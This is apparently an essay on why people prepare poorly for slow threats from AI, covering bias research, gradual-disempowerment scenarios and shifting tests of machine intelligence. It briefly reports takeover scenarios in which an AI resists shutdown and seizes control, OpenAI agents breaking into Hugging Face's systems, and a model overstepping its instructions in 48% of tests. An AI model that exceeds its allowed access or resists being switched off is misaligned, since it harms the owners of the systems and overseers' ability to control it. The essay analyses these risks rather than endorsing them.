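# Why people prepare poorly for slow technological threats, and for AI in particular

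## What it means to neglect a slow technological threat

Many writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that societies prepare badly for dangers that build up slowly, and that AI is at least partly a danger of that kind. The usual explanations are that people keep revising what counts as intelligence, believe hopeful stories about automation, and expect the future to resemble the past. Psychologists and management scholars developed much of this argument before the present AI boom, in work on floods, terrorism and climate change. The argument is easy to abuse, since anyone who fears something can accuse everyone else of neglecting it. Whether the accusation is fair depends a good deal on what counts as neglect and as a slow threat.

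### Four terms

A **slow-onset threat** is a danger whose harm builds up in small steps over years, with no single event that marks its start. Hearing loss from a noisy workplace is a common example. No particular shift does the damage, and much of it is permanent by the time a worker struggles to follow a conversation. The definition covers only how the harm begins, so a slow-onset threat may still end abruptly.

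**Preparation** is action taken before the harm arrives that requires money, effort or restraint, such as research, rules, reserves or limits. Worry and discussion do not count, so a family that talks about flooding every spring but never raises its house above the water line has not prepared. Howard Kunreuther, who studied decisions about risk at the Wharton School, discusses owners of flooded houses who face this choice in Penn Today's *Why don’t we better prepare for disasters?* They would pay to raise the house at once and benefit for as long as it stands, probably decades, yet they tend to ask what they will get back in two or three years.

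**Complacency** means preparing less than one's own evidence warrants. Someone who has never heard of a hazard is ignorant rather than complacent, and someone who has studied it and found little to fear may be wrong without being complacent. *The Ostrich Paradox* (Meyer and Kunreuther, 2017) describes a clearer case, in which householders buy flood insurance after a disaster and cancel it a few years later because they have made no claim. They may do this while sincerely saying that floods frighten them. A few years without a flood provide almost no evidence about the risk. A flood with a 1% chance each year has about a 22% chance of striking at least once in 25 years (1 − 0.99²⁵), and that chance is the same when the household cancels its policy as when it bought it. (Meyer and Kunreuther's own summary puts the figure at more than one in four, which is slightly too high.)

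A **cognitive bias** is a systematic tendency of judgement to depart from what the evidence or sound reasoning supports. The errors lean one way instead of cancelling out. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes an experiment in which psychology students predicted when they would hand in their theses. They took 55 days on average, 22 days longer than they had expected and seven days longer than their worst-case forecast.

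Bias and under-preparation can each occur without the other. A minister may understand a danger perfectly but leave it to a successor because voters would punish the cost of addressing it. A bias can also produce too much alarm. For example, people overestimate how often rare causes kill and underestimate how often common ones do, as Yudkowsky also reports.

### Which AI risks are slow

In the most familiar AI catastrophe scenario, an AI system far more capable than any person pursues a goal its makers gave it, works out that being switched off would interfere, and suddenly seizes control. Such a takeover would have an identifiable actor and a rough date. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event causes an existential catastrophe, meaning one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

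Kasirzadeh's alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. In her imagined 2040, hacks of household devices, which at first look like isolated crimes, grow into attacks on power grids. Fabricated content makes public argument nearly impossible, surveillance spreads, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. These are all recognisable social problems, and each makes the others harder to handle. The final trigger can be a modest event that a more resilient society would have survived. Kasirzadeh compares this pattern to the build-up of greenhouse gases, where each emission is minor. Her scenario is a thought experiment, so it shows that this path to collapse is coherent but not how likely it is.

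Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over economies, states and cultures without any triggering event. In their view, these systems serve human interests tolerably well partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly, though less visibly, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. Labour has received around 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70% of it, so an economy that ignored people would have had neither workers nor customers. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose their wages and, with them, their power as consumers. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. This can happen without anyone intending it, because firms that insist on human decisions lose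 business to firms that do not.

The milder version of this outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, matters most for neglect. People grow richer while their share of economic influence shrinks, and growth figures look excellent throughout. In the harsher, absolute version, people cannot afford necessities because AI-run activity outbids them for land and energy.

Growing dependence on AI and loss of skill are a slow risk on a smaller scale, and researchers have tested for them in experiments. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised trials with 1,222 people. In one, participants worked through twelve fraction problems, some of them with a chatbot that already had each answer. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. People who had used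 it solved 57% of these, against 74% in the control group, and skipped 20%, against 11%. Part of that gap may have been an artefact, because the researchers dropped participants who solved too few of the early problems, and the chatbot could help weak participants solve enough to stay in. A second trial instead screened everyone with an unaided pretest. There, chatbot users solved 71% of the problems, against 77% in the control group, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

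The losses were largest among people who said they had mainly asked for answers, but they chose to do so, so asking for answers may not have caused the larger losses. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and pay did not depend on correct answers. The trials therefore support only the first small step of a slow-onset harm. Liu and colleagues conjecture that such steps add up over years of use.

These risks lack the features that make a takeover easy to recognise. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event. It concludes that much of the remedy lies downstream, in how society absorbs AI and meets people's needs. A laboratory can test a model for deception, but no test of a single model can show that governments are coming to need their citizens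 less.

Jedlička (2026) raises a serious objection to gradual scenarios in general. *Why do we need social singularity?* complains that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. Their societies drift towards disaster without strikes, bans, mass movements or changes of heart, whereas real societies have repeatedly fought over new technologies and redirected them. People may even react to the expectation of advanced AI well before it arrives. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they argue that companies which profit from replacing people will spend the proceeds on influencing law and opinion, so resistance becomes harder as the need for it grows. That mechanism is plausible, but they argue for it only in outline and do not measure it. Jedlička's objection seems decisive against any claim that the slide is inevitable, but much weaker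 against the claim that it is possible, since such resistance may not come in time.

### Earlier versions of the argument

In 2004 the management scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins put forward the influential idea of a "predictable surprise", an event that catches an organisation off guard although its leaders had all the information they needed to foresee it. Two years later Bazerman applied the idea to global warming in *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise*. He sorts the causes into cognitive ones, such as people's trust that some invention will turn up; organisational ones, such as the lack of any agency responsible for preventing the disaster; and political ones, such as a small group with a lot to lose lobbying harder than a large group with a little to gain. To prevent a predictable surprise, leaders have to recognise the threat, give it priority and mobilise resources,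 and they can fail at any of these steps. Bazerman argues that leaders had already recognised the threat of climate change but failed to give it priority.

AI does not obviously fit Bazerman's account of a predictable surprise, in which the details are uncertain but "there is little uncertainty that a large disaster awaits." Informed people disagree about whether AI will lead to a large disaster.

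Hindsight also tends to make past disasters look more neglected than they were. Bazerman observes that sealing cockpit doors before September 11, 2001 would have cost about $1 billion and prevented the attacks. Against this sort of reasoning, Yudkowsky argues that preventing the loss of the space shuttle Challenger would have meant attending to every warning sign that looked as bad as the faulty seals, without knowing which one mattered. He cites an experiment based on a real lawsuit, about a city that had hired nobody to watch a drawbridge. Of the people who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought a flood too unlikely to justify precautions. Of those who also learned that a flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent, and telling people to guard against hindsight hardly changed the figure.

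In his chapter, Yudkowsky applied the psychology of bias to dangers that could end civilisation, including AI. Some of his examples involve the influence of other people. In one experiment, smoke seeped into a room, and 75% of people who were alone reported it, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. He acknowledged that nobody had yet run experiments on existential risk. He also warned readers against diagnosing opponents' biases before addressing their factual claims, and that warning applies to attempts to explain disagreement about AI as the result of bias.

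Meyer and Kunreuther's *The Ostrich Paradox* is the most practical of the three works. It names six biases behind poor disaster planning: myopia (short horizons), amnesia (forgetting past disasters), optimism, inertia, simplification (attending to only a few of the relevant facts) and herding (copying the neighbours). Meyer and Kunreuther told Wharton Magazine that ostriches have adapted to their physical limits, and that people should likewise plan around their mental ones, for example with flood insurance that renews itself unless the owner opts out. But the book is about rare events such as hurricanes, which strike within hours. Myopia and inertia also apply readily to slow threats, but amnesia does not apply to a danger that has caused no past disasters.

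So the support for the thesis comes from related cases. Bazerman's example was slow but nearly certain, Meyer and Kunreuther's were sudden but uncertain, and most of Yudkowsky's evidence came from laboratory tasks. A slow and uncertain technological danger combines the difficulties of all of them.

### The thesis in four claims

Applied to AI, the argument needs all of the following to be true:

1. The threat warrants preparation.
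2. Actual preparation falls short of what the threat warrants.
3. Specific habits of thought and social arrangements explain the shortfall.
4. Those habits and arrangements are at work in the case of AI.

People often argue for one of these claims and assume the rest. Polls that find widespread worry do not settle the second claim, because people can worry about a threat without preparing for it. The treaty that protected the ozone layer is evidence against any version of the third claim in which human nature always leads people to neglect slow threats.

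The third claim also covers two different problems, errors of reasoning and poor incentives. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The experts held AI developers, governments and standards bodies most responsible for dealing with AI risks, and judged users and the public most exposed to them. A developer who spends too little on safety because others will bear the harm has made no error of reasoning. Better information about biases would not change that decision, but liability law might.

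### Why low spending does not prove neglect

The second claim is the one people most often support with a budget figure, comparing the large sums spent on building AI with the small sums spent on making it safe. A small invented example shows what the figure leaves out.

Suppose chemicals are seeping from an old factory towards a town's wells. Engineers estimate a 10% chance that they will reach the wells in thirty years and cause $500 million in damage, so the expected loss is $50 million. A barrier would cost $20 million, but in the local soil it would only lower the chance to 8%, which reduces the expected loss by $10 million. The town should not build the barrier, even though the threat is real and large.

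If the soil were different and the same barrier lowered the chance to 4%, it would prevent $30 million in expected damage for $20 million. A town that knew this and still spent nothing would be complacent, though its budget would be zero in both cases. Preparation is worthwhile when the *reduction* in probability, multiplied by the damage, exceeds the cost. Saeri and colleagues cite an international standard that advises spreading effort in proportion to expected harm. That advice is incomplete, because the expected harm was $50 million on either soil but the barrier was worth building on only one.

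The benefit of preparing for a slow threat is far off, and the calculation above treats a dollar in thirty years as equal to a dollar today. If the town discounts the future at 1% a year, the $30 million saving is worth about $22 million now, and the barrier is still worth building. At 3%, the saving is worth about $12 million, and the barrier is not worth building. Bazerman counts heavy discounting as a bias, and his example of taking $20,000 today over $24,000 in a year does look like a mistake for most people. But careful people disagree about whether to use 1% or 3%, and when the harm is three decades away, that choice can decide whether a protection like the barrier is worth building.

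The survey by Saeri and colleagues provides some of the inputs for AI. If organisations and governments carry on as they are, the experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years above 10% for 18 of 24 types of risk. A catastrophe here means, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With practical safeguards, only five types stayed above 10%. Two of those five are close to the slow risks described above: inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. If these estimates are right, preparation would reduce the risk, as the first claim requires. But the experts did not estimate what the safeguards would cost, and Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as averages of belief, not frequencies checked against events.

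The arithmetic is least helpful when the stakes are highest. People don't agree on how to value the loss from permanent disempowerment, and if that loss is large enough, almost any probability above zero will appear to justify almost any spending. The decision then depends on the probability, and people are poor at stating how sure they are. In one study that Yudkowsky cites, participants gave ranges that they were 98% confident contained the right answer to general-knowledge questions, but the answer fell outside the range 43% of the time. Waiting for better estimates is sensible when the remedy will still be available later, but it may not be available if Kulveit and colleagues are right that people lose the means to resist as they lose influence.

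## How the standard for machine intelligence keeps changing

Writers who blame habits of thought for poor preparation often start with the way people talk about intelligence. A machine does something that used to require a clever person, and a few years later people call the machine ordinary software. If this happens after every advance, no advance will look like a warning. There are good examples of this pattern, but it can arise in several ways, some of which involve no error.

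### The AI effect

The **AI effect** is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, wrote in *Machines Who Think* that whenever somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve a simple informal problem, critics replied that this was not thinking. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that once researchers understand a piece of intelligence, people call it just computation. The best-known version comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler, usually quoted as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler later said he had been misquoted and had defined intelligence, not AI, as whatever machines haven't done yet.

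The usual misquotation of Tesler describes a change in what people call "AI". Once software could read printed text reliably, companies sold it as scanning software, and the name "AI" stayed with unsolved problems. This relabeling is mildly unfair to AI researchers, but it need not change what anyone believes about machines. Tesler's own wording describes a change in the concept of intelligence, and only that kind of change could lead people to underrate what a machine has done.

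Such a change could have three explanations. One is motivated retreat, in which people want intelligence to belong to humans and so abandon any test that a machine passes. If this is right, the same person would accept a test before a machine passes it and reject it afterwards, without having learned anything relevant about how the machine passed.

Another reason the standard changes is that people are correcting a mistake. The test was a stand-in for some broader ability, and a machine's success showed that it was a bad one. If this is the reason, there should be some new evidence, such as a machine that passes the test and can do nothing else. The explanation is also more credible if critics raised the objection before any machine had passed.

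The last explanation is that nobody changed position. One group proposed the test and another rejected the result, but an observer who speaks of "people" treats both groups as a single person who broke a promise.

### Chess and Go

In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that a machine capable of skilful chess would force people either to admit that machines can think or to narrow their idea of thinking. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon suggested that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort.

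In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program built only for chess would ever beat every human player. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry.

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined around 200 million positions a second and could only play chess. In February 1996, after an earlier version won a single game against Kasparov, Hofstadter had already told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He said a machine could bypass deep thinking, just as an aircraft flies without flapping its wings.

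Hofstadter had good reason to drop chess as a test of intelligence, although dropping it when a machine was passing looks like motivated retreat. His forecast assumed that championship chess required general ability, and Deep Blue showed that it did not. Had he kept the test, he would have had to credit Deep Blue with a general intelligence that it plainly lacked. He also did not keep defending human uniqueness regardless of the evidence. In 2023 he told an interviewer that language models had made some of his deepest beliefs collapse, and that he feared machines would soon eclipse humanity.

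Other tests have failed in the same way as chess, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) offers an explanation. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have what they call strange intelligence, which is superhuman at some tasks and subhuman at others, sometimes within a single field. Among humans, skill at one kind of puzzle may correlate with other abilities, so a short test can stand in for a long one, but that correlation holds at best within one species. The best chess program cannot find its way to city hall, and a self-driving car cannot make a legal chess move even with the board in full view of its cameras. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this obviously does not establish human-level general intelligence.

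They also doubt that any fixed standard is available. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and they see no neutral way to weigh those goals and environments against one another. Two equally reasonable scoring systems might disagree about whether a machine ranks above or below people. If they are right, some movement in the standard is unavoidable.

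Their view can also help identify when people change the standard to avoid conceding that a machine is intelligent, because it applies to failures as well as successes. A strange intelligence will sometimes get an easy question wrong, and that error does not by itself show that it lacks great general ability. Someone who dismisses a chess victory as narrow but treats one silly arithmetic mistake as proof that the machine is stupid is discounting evidence in only one direction, which is a better sign of bias than changing the test is.

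The next test was Go, which has far too many possible continuations for a machine to win by searching as Deep Blue did. In July 1997 the *New York Times* quoted the astrophysicist Piet Hut, who thought it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at the game. The reporter, George Johnson, added that a victory over a human champion would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as the real thing. AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, 19 years after the article. It had learned partly from human games and partly by playing against itself, so its win was harder to dismiss as brute force.

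The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then both at Stanford, told Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, that conversations about AlphaGo and similar milestones tended to turn defensive and drift towards what AI still could not do. With each advance, Monin heard that it was only mimicry and pattern matching, though humans also learn by imitation and rely on faulty shortcuts. This is the most suggestive historical evidence that people change the standard because they don't want machines to meet it, but it is an informal observation, and nobody checked whether the people who sounded defensive had ever accepted Go as a test of intelligence.

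Evidence for correction arrived later. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained programs to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. Their best attack won more than 97% of its games, mostly by getting KataGo to misjudge a large ring of stones, and a human amateur then learned the method and used it to beat KataGo. A superhuman player had missed something that ordinary players can see, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect. But this can't have been why people were unimpressed by AlphaGo in 2016, because they didn't know about it then.

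### The Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and then tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years a machine would fool an average judge at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran this version of the test with 284 participants in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Judges talked for five minutes with a person and a machine side by side. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a young, slightly awkward internet user, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

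Very few people concluded that machines could now think. Some of that indifference may well have been motivated reasoning, but the main objections to the test were more than forty years old. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a system could produce the right answers by following rules without understanding any of them. A year later Ned Block imagined a machine that passes the test by looking up a stored, sensible reply to every possible conversation of a given length. No machine was close to passing at the time, so neither was changing the standard in response to a result. The people who doubted the test in 1980 were also mostly not the ones who had believed in it.

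The experiment supports the doubters. GPT-4.5 convinced judges it was human 73% of the time when told to play a character, but only 36% of the time without that instruction. Its knowledge and reasoning ability were the same in both conditions, so the difference must have come from acting. Many judges relied on small talk, which is a sensible way to spot a bad impersonation but doesn't measure intelligence well.

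### The ARC-AGI series

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist François Chollet argued that developers can make a system skilled at almost any task by giving it enough practice data, so a test of intelligence should instead measure how efficiently a system learns something new. He designed a set of puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, to measure this. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few examples of coloured grids changing according to a hidden rule and must apply the rule to another grid. People found most of the puzzles easy, but AI systems did badly for years. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored about 76% within the test's cost limit. Chollet called this a real advance but said o3 was not AGI, and a harder set of puzzles followed in 2025.

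The third set, from 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports that humans can solve every game and that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored either 62.7% or 99.9%.

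Both figures are correct, but they come from different harnesses, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. With the Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. With the Provider Adapter, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and OpenAI's software condensed long histories to fit the model's input limit. Even with its reasoning setting turned off, Astra scored 96.7% using the adapter, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% using the Standard harness, depending on the setting.

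OpenAI had been making this point since July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many outlets, including The Next Web, had compared Astra's 99.9% adapter score with Sol's 7.8% Standard score. A fair comparison uses Astra's Standard score of 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's. The Standard score is better for comparing companies, but the adapter score is probably more informative about what Astra can do in use, because a customer has no reason to switch off its memory.

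ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it does not claim that Astra qualifies. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. ARC Prize had already warned when it launched the test that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it is not changing its standard in response to Astra's result. It also admits that its staff wrongly expected machines to need many more moves than people, even on games the machines eventually solved. Astra, using the adapter, needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

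The plans for the next test are harder to defend. ARC Prize is considering how to measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and then uses the improvement to improve itself further. For ARC-AGI-3, it compared AI systems with about 500 members of the public who had no special experience with puzzles. Most of them would presumably fail a test of open-ended innovation. Such a test might be very useful, but it would no longer measure the gap between machines and ordinary people, which was the purpose of the series.

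The cases favour correction as the explanation for chess, and a mixture of correction and long-standing disagreement for the Turing test. ARC-AGI is correction by design. Motivated retreat remains a plausible explanation for some reactions to Go, but showing it would require a record of what the same people said before and after, which doesn't exist for most of them.

### What experiments have found

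Psychologists can avoid that problem by telling only some people about AI progress. Santoro and Monin did this in five studies with 5,111 participants, and their 2023 paper also uses the name "AI effect".

The researchers began with 20 human attributes. Ten seemed to be shared by people and AI: doing computations, using language, implementing rules, forecasting, using logic, communicating, recognising faces, remembering, sensing temperatures and detecting sounds. The other ten seemed distinctively human: having culture, beliefs, humour, morality, spirituality, desires, happiness, love, a personality and relationships. According to Simmons, 200 people first confirmed this division by rating humans as more capable than AI on all 20 attributes, but only slightly more capable on the shared ones.

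In the main test, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or, in the control group, the remarkable qualities of trees. They then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential. Further studies tested whether participants were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and whether the effect came from thinking of any non-human thing in human terms. In the last study, merely mentioning that AI was advancing produced the effect.

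The researchers asked what is essential to being human, which is a different question from what counts as intelligence. Their finding therefore doesn't prove that people redefine intelligence to keep machines out, though it is often taken as proof. A person can come to believe that love matters more to being human without changing her mind about whether chess or logic takes intelligence.

Santoro and Monin expected people to rate the shared traits, such as logic and language, as less essential after hearing that machines were good at them. In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they report that participants did not. These traits are closer to what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, so if people redefined intelligence whenever a machine acquired some of it, these ratings should have fallen. The researchers collected their data before ChatGPT was widely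 known, and daily use of such systems may since have changed the reaction in either direction.

A later set of experiments did find that people saw a trait as less distinctively human when machines seemed to share it. In *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied agency, which they define as the capacity to think and act. In their first experiment, with 240 people, some read that systems such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, some read that robots were still in their infancy, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average was 4.65 among those who had read about capable machines, 5.01 in the control group and 5.20 among those who had read about limited ones. The first group's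 average was 0.46 standard deviations below the control group's and 0.59 below the third group's, which psychologists would call medium-sized effects.

The result is hard to interpret because people had to weigh humans against robots on a single scale. Someone who has just read that robots plan well may shift towards the robot end without thinking that planning matters any less to people. Santoro and Monin asked about humans alone and found no such drop. Xu and colleagues argue that the cause is a feeling that the line between humans and machines is dissolving. In their second experiment, with 350 people, that feeling rose sharply after the text about capable robots. But they measured it by asking people whether they agreed with statements such as that robots blur the boundary between humans and machines, and someone could calmly agree with that as a description of the article.

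Contact with the machines may have a different effect. The psychologist Farid Pazhoohi asked people about their own agency and experience, and how uniquely human these are, before and after they saw answers from language models. Afterwards they rated both capacities more highly in themselves but regarded them as *less* uniquely human. They seem to have kept their self-respect while giving up the claim to uniqueness that motivated retreat is supposed to protect.

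### Standards that moved the other way

Redefinition can also make machines sound more capable than they are. In 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, both publicly claimed that AGI had arrived or very nearly had. Huang's claim relied on an unusual definition that the podcaster Lex Fridman had put to him, an AI that could start and run a company worth a billion dollars. Google DeepMind defines AGI as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and ARC Prize defines it by how efficiently a system learns. The same machine could meet some of these definitions and fail others. Much of the public argument over whether AGI exists is therefore between people with different standards, and it would continue even if they agreed on all the facts.

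Money also influences the choice of definition. Under OpenAI's early agreements with Microsoft, its largest investor, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain if the board declared AGI early, while Microsoft benefited from delay. *The Information* reported in 2024 that the companies had tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits, a threshold that has little to do with intelligence. A new agreement in October 2025 gave the decision to a panel of independent experts. In April 2026 the companies agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would no longer depend on technical progress, which removed much of their reason to argue over the definition.

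The US government has since gone further than either company. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on September 29, tells federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official communications, as far as the law allows. A week earlier, he had complained at the United Nations that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) describes the order as an attempt to repair the technology's poor public image.

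The order gives a new name, "Super Intelligence", to whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. The legal definition covers roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, so a program that suggests films could qualify. Among philosophers, the word has had a far more demanding meaning since Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which reserved it for an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in nearly every domain.

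A more fitting definition may follow. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, 2026, to propose wording for a new law. No public report of a proposal had surfaced by then, though the order does not require publication. The old definition applies in the meantime. Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* reports that in a social media post on November 28, Trump criticised a Fox News host for saying "artificial" and announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would soon make "Super Intelligence" mandatory. A binding rule would probably need a formal rulemaking process, and companies could challenge it as compelled speech.

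### From redefinition to neglect

The argument that connects all this with poor preparation is usually left implicit. Written out, it runs as follows:

1. People prepare only for machines that they regard as really intelligent.
2. Whenever a machine achieves something, people decide that the achievement did not take real intelligence.
3. Therefore no achievement leads people to prepare.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but neither premise is true as it stands.

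People prepare for dangers they consider mindless. They vaccinate against viruses and put guard rails on mountain roads. A machine can be dangerous in the same way, because the harm depends on what it can do, not on what people call it. A program that can find and exploit flaws in a hospital's software is just as dangerous after an expert shows that it works by "mere pattern matching".

Developers already test models for specific abilities without settling whether the models are intelligent. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what its instructions allow. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra 0%. These are the company's own figures.

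A defender of the argument can reply that this shows how people *should* judge danger, while the premise is about how they actually judge it. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence. In four experiments, 2,702 people read descriptions of an AI as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to feel), both or neither. Sentience did more to convince readers that the AI had a mind, but autonomy did more to make it seem threatening. This is some evidence against the claim that people fear only real minds.

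In the same experiments, describing the AI as autonomous made people feel more threatened but did not affect which policies they supported. Pauketat and colleagues cite earlier work in which descriptions of autonomous robots increased support for halting robotics research, so the evidence on policy is mixed. Support for a policy is also only an opinion, and expressing it requires no sacrifice. These experiments varied autonomy and sentience, not intelligence, and no participants redefined intelligence.

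People do not always explain an achievement away. Hofstadter became alarmed, Pazhoohi's participants made some concessions, and Huang sided with the machines. Some achievements have also led to action. China's government published a national plan for AI in July 2017, two months after AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie, though the plan was more about building AI than guarding against it. ChatGPT is a clearer example. Within a year of its release in November 2022, Britain had promised £100 million for a task force on advanced AI and turned it into a permanent safety institute. Britain made these preparations while experts were still arguing over whether language models understood anything.

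Calling an achievement "just search" or "just statistics" may lead people to expect that the system will fail at the next task, and so to underestimate what is coming. They can make this mistake without believing that only real minds are dangerous. But such dismissals are sometimes correct. People who dismissed Deep Blue as a chess calculator were right that it would never do anything else, and they lost nothing by not preparing for it. Dismissing an achievement does harm only if the achievement was a sign of broader ability, which is hard to know in advance.

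The claim that redefinition leads people to prepare less is still a conjecture, because no published study appears to link the two in either version of the argument. Researchers could test it with a simple experiment. They could show all participants the same AI achievement, give half of them an explanation that makes it sound mechanical, and see whether that half will give up less of their own money for a precaution against such systems.

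The danger is more concrete when an institution promises to act once a disputed term applies. OpenAI's 2018 charter says that if another careful, well-intentioned project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help. Preparation requires demanding commitments like this, but this one depends on a term whose meaning OpenAI and Microsoft spent years renegotiating. Even without any bias, a company under pressure could avoid the promise indefinitely by insisting that its rival's system is not quite AGI. Promises tied to particular abilities, such as an AI system's ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, are harder to avoid in this way, although people can still argue about how to measure the ability.

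## Optimistic stories about automation

People can accept that machines are becoming very capable and still see no reason to prepare, because they expect those capabilities to deal with the dangers too. Critics of AI companies often say that hopeful talk encourages this attitude. Whether it does depends partly on the kind of talk.

### Stories, forecasts and optimism bias

A **utopian narrative** is a story in which a technology by itself brings abundance or solves the problems it creates. A doctor who writes only that AI will cure cancer is telling such a story, and it leaves her readers nothing to do but wait. If she writes that AI could cure most cancers, provided that hospitals share their data and nobody uses the same systems to design viruses, her story is not utopian in this sense, because the outcome depends on what people do.

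A forecast can be as cheerful as a utopian story, but it includes specifics that could turn out false, such as a date or a quantity. "AI will bring abundance" becomes a forecast once someone adds how much, for whom and by when. Many utopian stories contain forecasts, and some of those come true, so calling a story utopian does not refute it.

**Optimism bias** is the tendency to overestimate the chance of good outcomes and underestimate the chance of bad ones. In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their own chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. On average, they thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones, which cannot be true of a whole class. Other students then listed what affected their own chances. Reading these lists made another group less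 optimistic, though still not fully realistic, so people may be too optimistic partly because they forget that others have advantages too. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn objected in 2011 that some of this optimism may be a statistical artefact. For example, if a rare disease affects only a few people, most people can truthfully say that their risk is below average.

Weinstein's finding applies to AI mainly when people compare themselves with others. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 62% of Americans expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally over the next twenty years, but only 28% expected a major impact on themselves. That looks like optimism bias, since 32% expected AI to hurt workers generally more than help them and only 13% expected the reverse. The bias is less relevant to a disaster that would strike everyone. A person without optimism bias could still believe a utopian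 narrative if it was the only account of AI she had heard.

### What Keynes and Strauss expected

In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a hundred years people in the advanced countries would be four to eight times as well off and might work fifteen hours a week. He was right about income, as American output per person is already around six times its 1930 level. But with four years left, most full-time workers in rich countries still work 35 hours a week or more.

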